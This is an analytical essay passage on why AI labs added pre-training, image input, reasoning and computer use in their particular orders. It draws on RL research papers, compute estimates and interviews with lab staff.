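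## Why the steps came in this order

Four explanations are plausible for why the labs added their capability steps in similar but not identical orders. Each step may have needed the one before it. Labs may have been short of compute and spent it where it brought the most improvement. Progress may have been fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check. Pressure from customers and rivals may have determined what labs worked on first. All four could be partly true, so cases that contradict an explanation are at least as informative as cases that fit it.

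### How much order the prerequisites impose

The labs followed different sequences, so not every step strictly needed the one before. Agents do seem to need a language model first, as Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel, and agents that work from screenshots also seem to need image input. But reasoning does not require image input, since DeepSeek built R1 on a text-only model.

After pre-training there are three steps, which could come in six orders. Requiring images before computer use leaves three.

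| Order after pre-training | Who followed it |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, computer use | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Images, computer use, reasoning | Anthropic |
| Reasoning, images, computer use | DeepSeek's main models, which have not reached the last step |

The labs have taken or begun every order of steps that the prerequisites allow. The prerequisites can therefore explain why no lab succeeded by starting with computer use, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic took the steps in different orders.

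In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Bob McGrew said computer use had to wait years for multimodality to mature, and he made a similar argument about robots. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, whereas a company today can teach robots to fold laundry and pack egg crates within months because it can build on language models and strong vision encoders. But he also described a delay that a missing ability doesn't explain. While training o1, OpenAI already knew that it wanted the model to use tools while reasoning, but this was difficult to implement, and customers got it about six months later, with o3.

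### What RL needs from a base model

The link between pre-training and reasoning is the easiest to test, because researchers can alter a base model, apply the same RL and compare the results.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) did this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave the same RL training to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were poor at the game at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

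Even before the RL, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, then repeated the RL. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution reached a wrong answer, so it had evidently learned the habits rather than the answers. Fine-tuning on examples padded to the same length with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35%.

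The researchers also trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics, which they had selected for the same habits and rewritten with a larger Qwen model. GPT-3 trained on about 36,000 times as much text. The further training brought Llama level with Qwen after RL, while training on a control set without the habits did not. So the base model did need these habits before RL worked well, but adding them took little extra training once researchers knew which ones mattered. This evidence comes from one game and two small models, though, and a bigger model doesn't necessarily have the habits. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still seldom backtracked.

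The Countdown result leaves open whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it do more often what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of its attempts and problem B on 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average single-attempt score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the RL-trained model will solve only A.

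Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts each. Six RL algorithms gave much the same result. Because the base models might have guessed some answers correctly, the researchers read their successful solutions to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised a small model's results at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, did not teach models new ways of reasoning, but they left open whether much more RL would.

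In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) offered a way to reconcile this with more favourable results. (Xiang Yue is not the lead author of the earlier paper.) They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RL on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't raise pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised it by up to 42% and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. On this account, Yue and colleagues saw no new ability in the earlier paper because they had tested RL on kinds of problems that pre-training already covered well.

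The same experiments show how little preparation may be enough. The researchers set some problems in an unfamiliar context, as if moving an arithmetic problem from a zoo to a school. RL enabled the model to apply its skill in the new context when about 1% of the pre-training data had come from that context, even if those examples were very simple, but failed to do so with 0.1%.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) describes how a model developed shortcuts during RL. The researchers first taught it rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, too few to finish the harder ones one rule at a time. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved only 17.5% of the test set and nothing in the two hardest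 groups. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps without being shown any examples of this. For instance, it turned "bae" directly into "a". The researchers got a similar result by training the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

What RL can teach depends on the reward as well as the base model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When the researchers also rewarded models for getting closer to the quotation, RL could teach behaviour that the base model almost never showed. But they could measure closeness only because they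 knew the quotation, and nobody knows the answer to an unsolved research problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's writing RL has to change. RL had raised Qwen3-4B's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The changes were more substantial than 4% suggests, because the average answer of about 6,200 tokens contained roughly 250 substitutions, each of which affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

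The dispute over whether RL creates abilities is partly about definitions. If a base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it can technically solve the problem, but customers will almost never see the solution. The experiments are more useful for explaining the order of the steps. When only complete success earns a reward, RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek's disappointing result with a 32-billion-parameter model is consistent with this. But how capable the base model must be depends on the task, and a lab can lower that threshold with easier problems, partial credit or a few good examples. Pre-training therefore had to come before reasoning, though not necessarily at the scale of GPT-4.

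### Where the compute went

If scarce compute set the order, a lab should move to a new step when that step begins to offer more improvement per dollar, and hold back finished abilities when chips run short. OpenAI's turn from larger pre-training to RL around 2024 fits this explanation, as does the delay to GPT-4's image input during the 2023 chip shortage. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz that choosing the GPT models over video was a matter of "sequencing and timing", not of relative importance. In his experience, almost any mathematically sound idea now gives fairly good results. If so, a lab's choices depend less on what is possible than on what it has the compute to pursue. Brockman had spent most of the previous 18 months working on OpenAI's chips and training systems, which may colour his view but also gave him first-hand knowledge of the shortage.

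Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and to training runs whose results never became products, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. Researchers working on a new capability therefore compete mainly for compute to run experiments, long before anyone has to pay for a large training run. This is consistent with Noam Brown's account, in which he recalls colleagues arguing over compute for reasoning in late 2023. However, the estimate doesn't divide the spending between pre-training, images, reasoning and agents, so it can't show that OpenAI spent where returns were highest.

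Orion is hard to explain if labs invest where returns are highest. OpenAI kept trying to turn it into GPT-5 for more than 18 months while RL was becoming the better investment. Managers may have followed the returns they expected and overestimated Orion, but that explanation could fit any choice a lab makes, and nobody can test it without the lab's own forecasts.

A lab also has to choose between a larger model and a smaller one that thinks for longer. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, both models train on D tokens, and the larger one writes A tokens of answers over its lifetime. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes two. For the same total compute, the smaller model can write

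k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/A

times as many tokens per answer. For M = 14, this gives:

| Tokens the larger model writes in its lifetime | Tokens the smaller model can write per answer |
|---|---|
| A tenth of its training tokens | 404 times as many |
| As many as its training tokens | 53 times as many |
| Ten times its training tokens | 18 times as many |

A small model with few users can afford to think for a very long time, while one with hundreds of millions of users can't.

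Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models and another about 14 times as large. They had the smaller model either revise its answers or search among possible solutions with a verifier that scored each step. This extra thinking was often the better use of compute on easy and intermediate maths problems, and on some hard ones if the model had few users. On the hardest problems it helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice.

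Those findings date from August 2024, a month before o1-preview. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to revise its work, because even strong commercial models were bad at it. RL has since taught models to do this, so the point at which extra thinking stops helping has probably moved. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen search method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion parameters on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and R1 on MATH-500 and AIME. Both benchmarks test competition mathematics, and the best search method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

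Snell and colleagues took the trained models as given. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how a lab should train a model that will make many attempts at each question. The compute for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some models this way, and these did better, as the formulas had predicted.

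The largest model in the fit had only 901 million parameters, so applying the result to a frontier model is a big extrapolation. A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is correct. But if the result holds at larger sizes, the arrival of reasoning changed what a good pre-training run looks like. Labs would then have had a reason to prefer smaller models after 2024 even without a shortage of chips.

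### Answers that a program can check

RL is easiest to apply where a program can mark the answers, so models should improve first at such tasks. Within reasoning, they did, reaching a high standard in maths and programming contests well before they could do open-ended research. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions, but its models had never been exposed to a company's real, messy code. OpenAI became serious about this only around mid-2025, when a team began to build training environments that imitate ordinary software work, including interruptions.

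Checkable answers explain much less about the order of the steps. ChatGPT came before the reasoning models, although OpenAI trained it on people's preferences and no program can grade a conversation. Dota had a perfectly checkable result in 2017, yet it didn't lead to a general agent. The explanation would rule out little if it also counted pre-training as checkable because the next word of the text is known. Predicting the next frame of a video or the next move of a robot arm would then count too.

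Training on checkable tasks can also help with other tasks. McGrew said that work on maths makes a model better at legal reasoning. He contrasted this with a model's personality, which takes a lot of human effort to define and train. If he is right about legal reasoning, a lab can begin with maths and still make progress in subjects where it cannot mark answers automatically.

### Customers and rivals

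If the market set the order, labs would have started work on abilities that customers would pay for or that a rival had just launched. The short gaps between the labs' reasoning models fit this, and so does OpenAI's recent work on code. Brockman said OpenAI had fallen behind on making its coding products usable, and that it was healthy to see competitors do a good job. McGrew described training a frontier model as buying an option on valuable applications, and named coding as one that all the labs wanted.

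The early history doesn't fit a commercial explanation. OpenAI worked on computer control in 2016, when it had nothing to sell, and on reasoning in 2021, before ChatGPT had created a mass market. According to McGrew, its robotics research had no commercial motive and was meant to show what machine learning could do. OpenAI also closed Sora although some customers wanted to keep it. Commercial pressure seems to have influenced when labs launched products and which products they improved more than when they began the research. But its influence may have grown, because a lab that now spends billions on experiments needs customers or investors to pay for them.

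### Could a step have come years earlier?

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped lead the work on ChatGPT, said in an interview that a few people with full hindsight could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, three or four years before ChatGPT came out.

The hardware more or less supports him. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which Nvidia had announced in 2017 and which have a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In July 2017 Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs. If OpenAI had bought that many V100s and run them at 30% utilisation, GPT-3's training would have taken

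(3.14 × 10²³) / (5,000 × 0.3 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 million seconds

or about 19 days. Connecting so many chips for one run would have been hard in 2018, and the team would also have needed the text and the human ratings. But knowing Hoffmann and colleagues' correction, it could have trained a better model with the same compute.

A reasoning model for grade-school math was probably possible in 2021, but one like o1 would have needed at least a longer context window and a stronger base model. The 6-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's 2021 verifier paper solved 20.6% of the grade-school problems on the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have found at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 97% of the time, so RL would have had correct answers to reinforce. It would nearly always have failed on contest problems. GPT-3 also had a context window of only 2,048 tokens,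 while the RL-trained Qwen3-4B used about 6,500 on an average AIME problem.

Researchers could test this better by applying current RL methods to an old base model. Most experiments on RL and base models used models from 2024 or later, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which are too recent to represent GPT-3. Like DeepSeek's V3, they may also have picked up reasoning habits from chatbot answers on the web. OPT-175B would be a better choice because Meta built it in 2022 to match GPT-3. If current methods did little to improve its reasoning, the base model was probably what held reasoning back, but if they worked well, the missing part was the method.

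Neither result would show whether anyone could have found the method in 2021. A researcher who repeats the work today already knows that rewarding final answers is enough and that backtracking should be encouraged, so they can skip years of failed ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on work other than the final training of released models, which gives some idea of how valuable such knowledge is. OpenAI already had both the transformer and the RL method behind ChatGPT in 2018.
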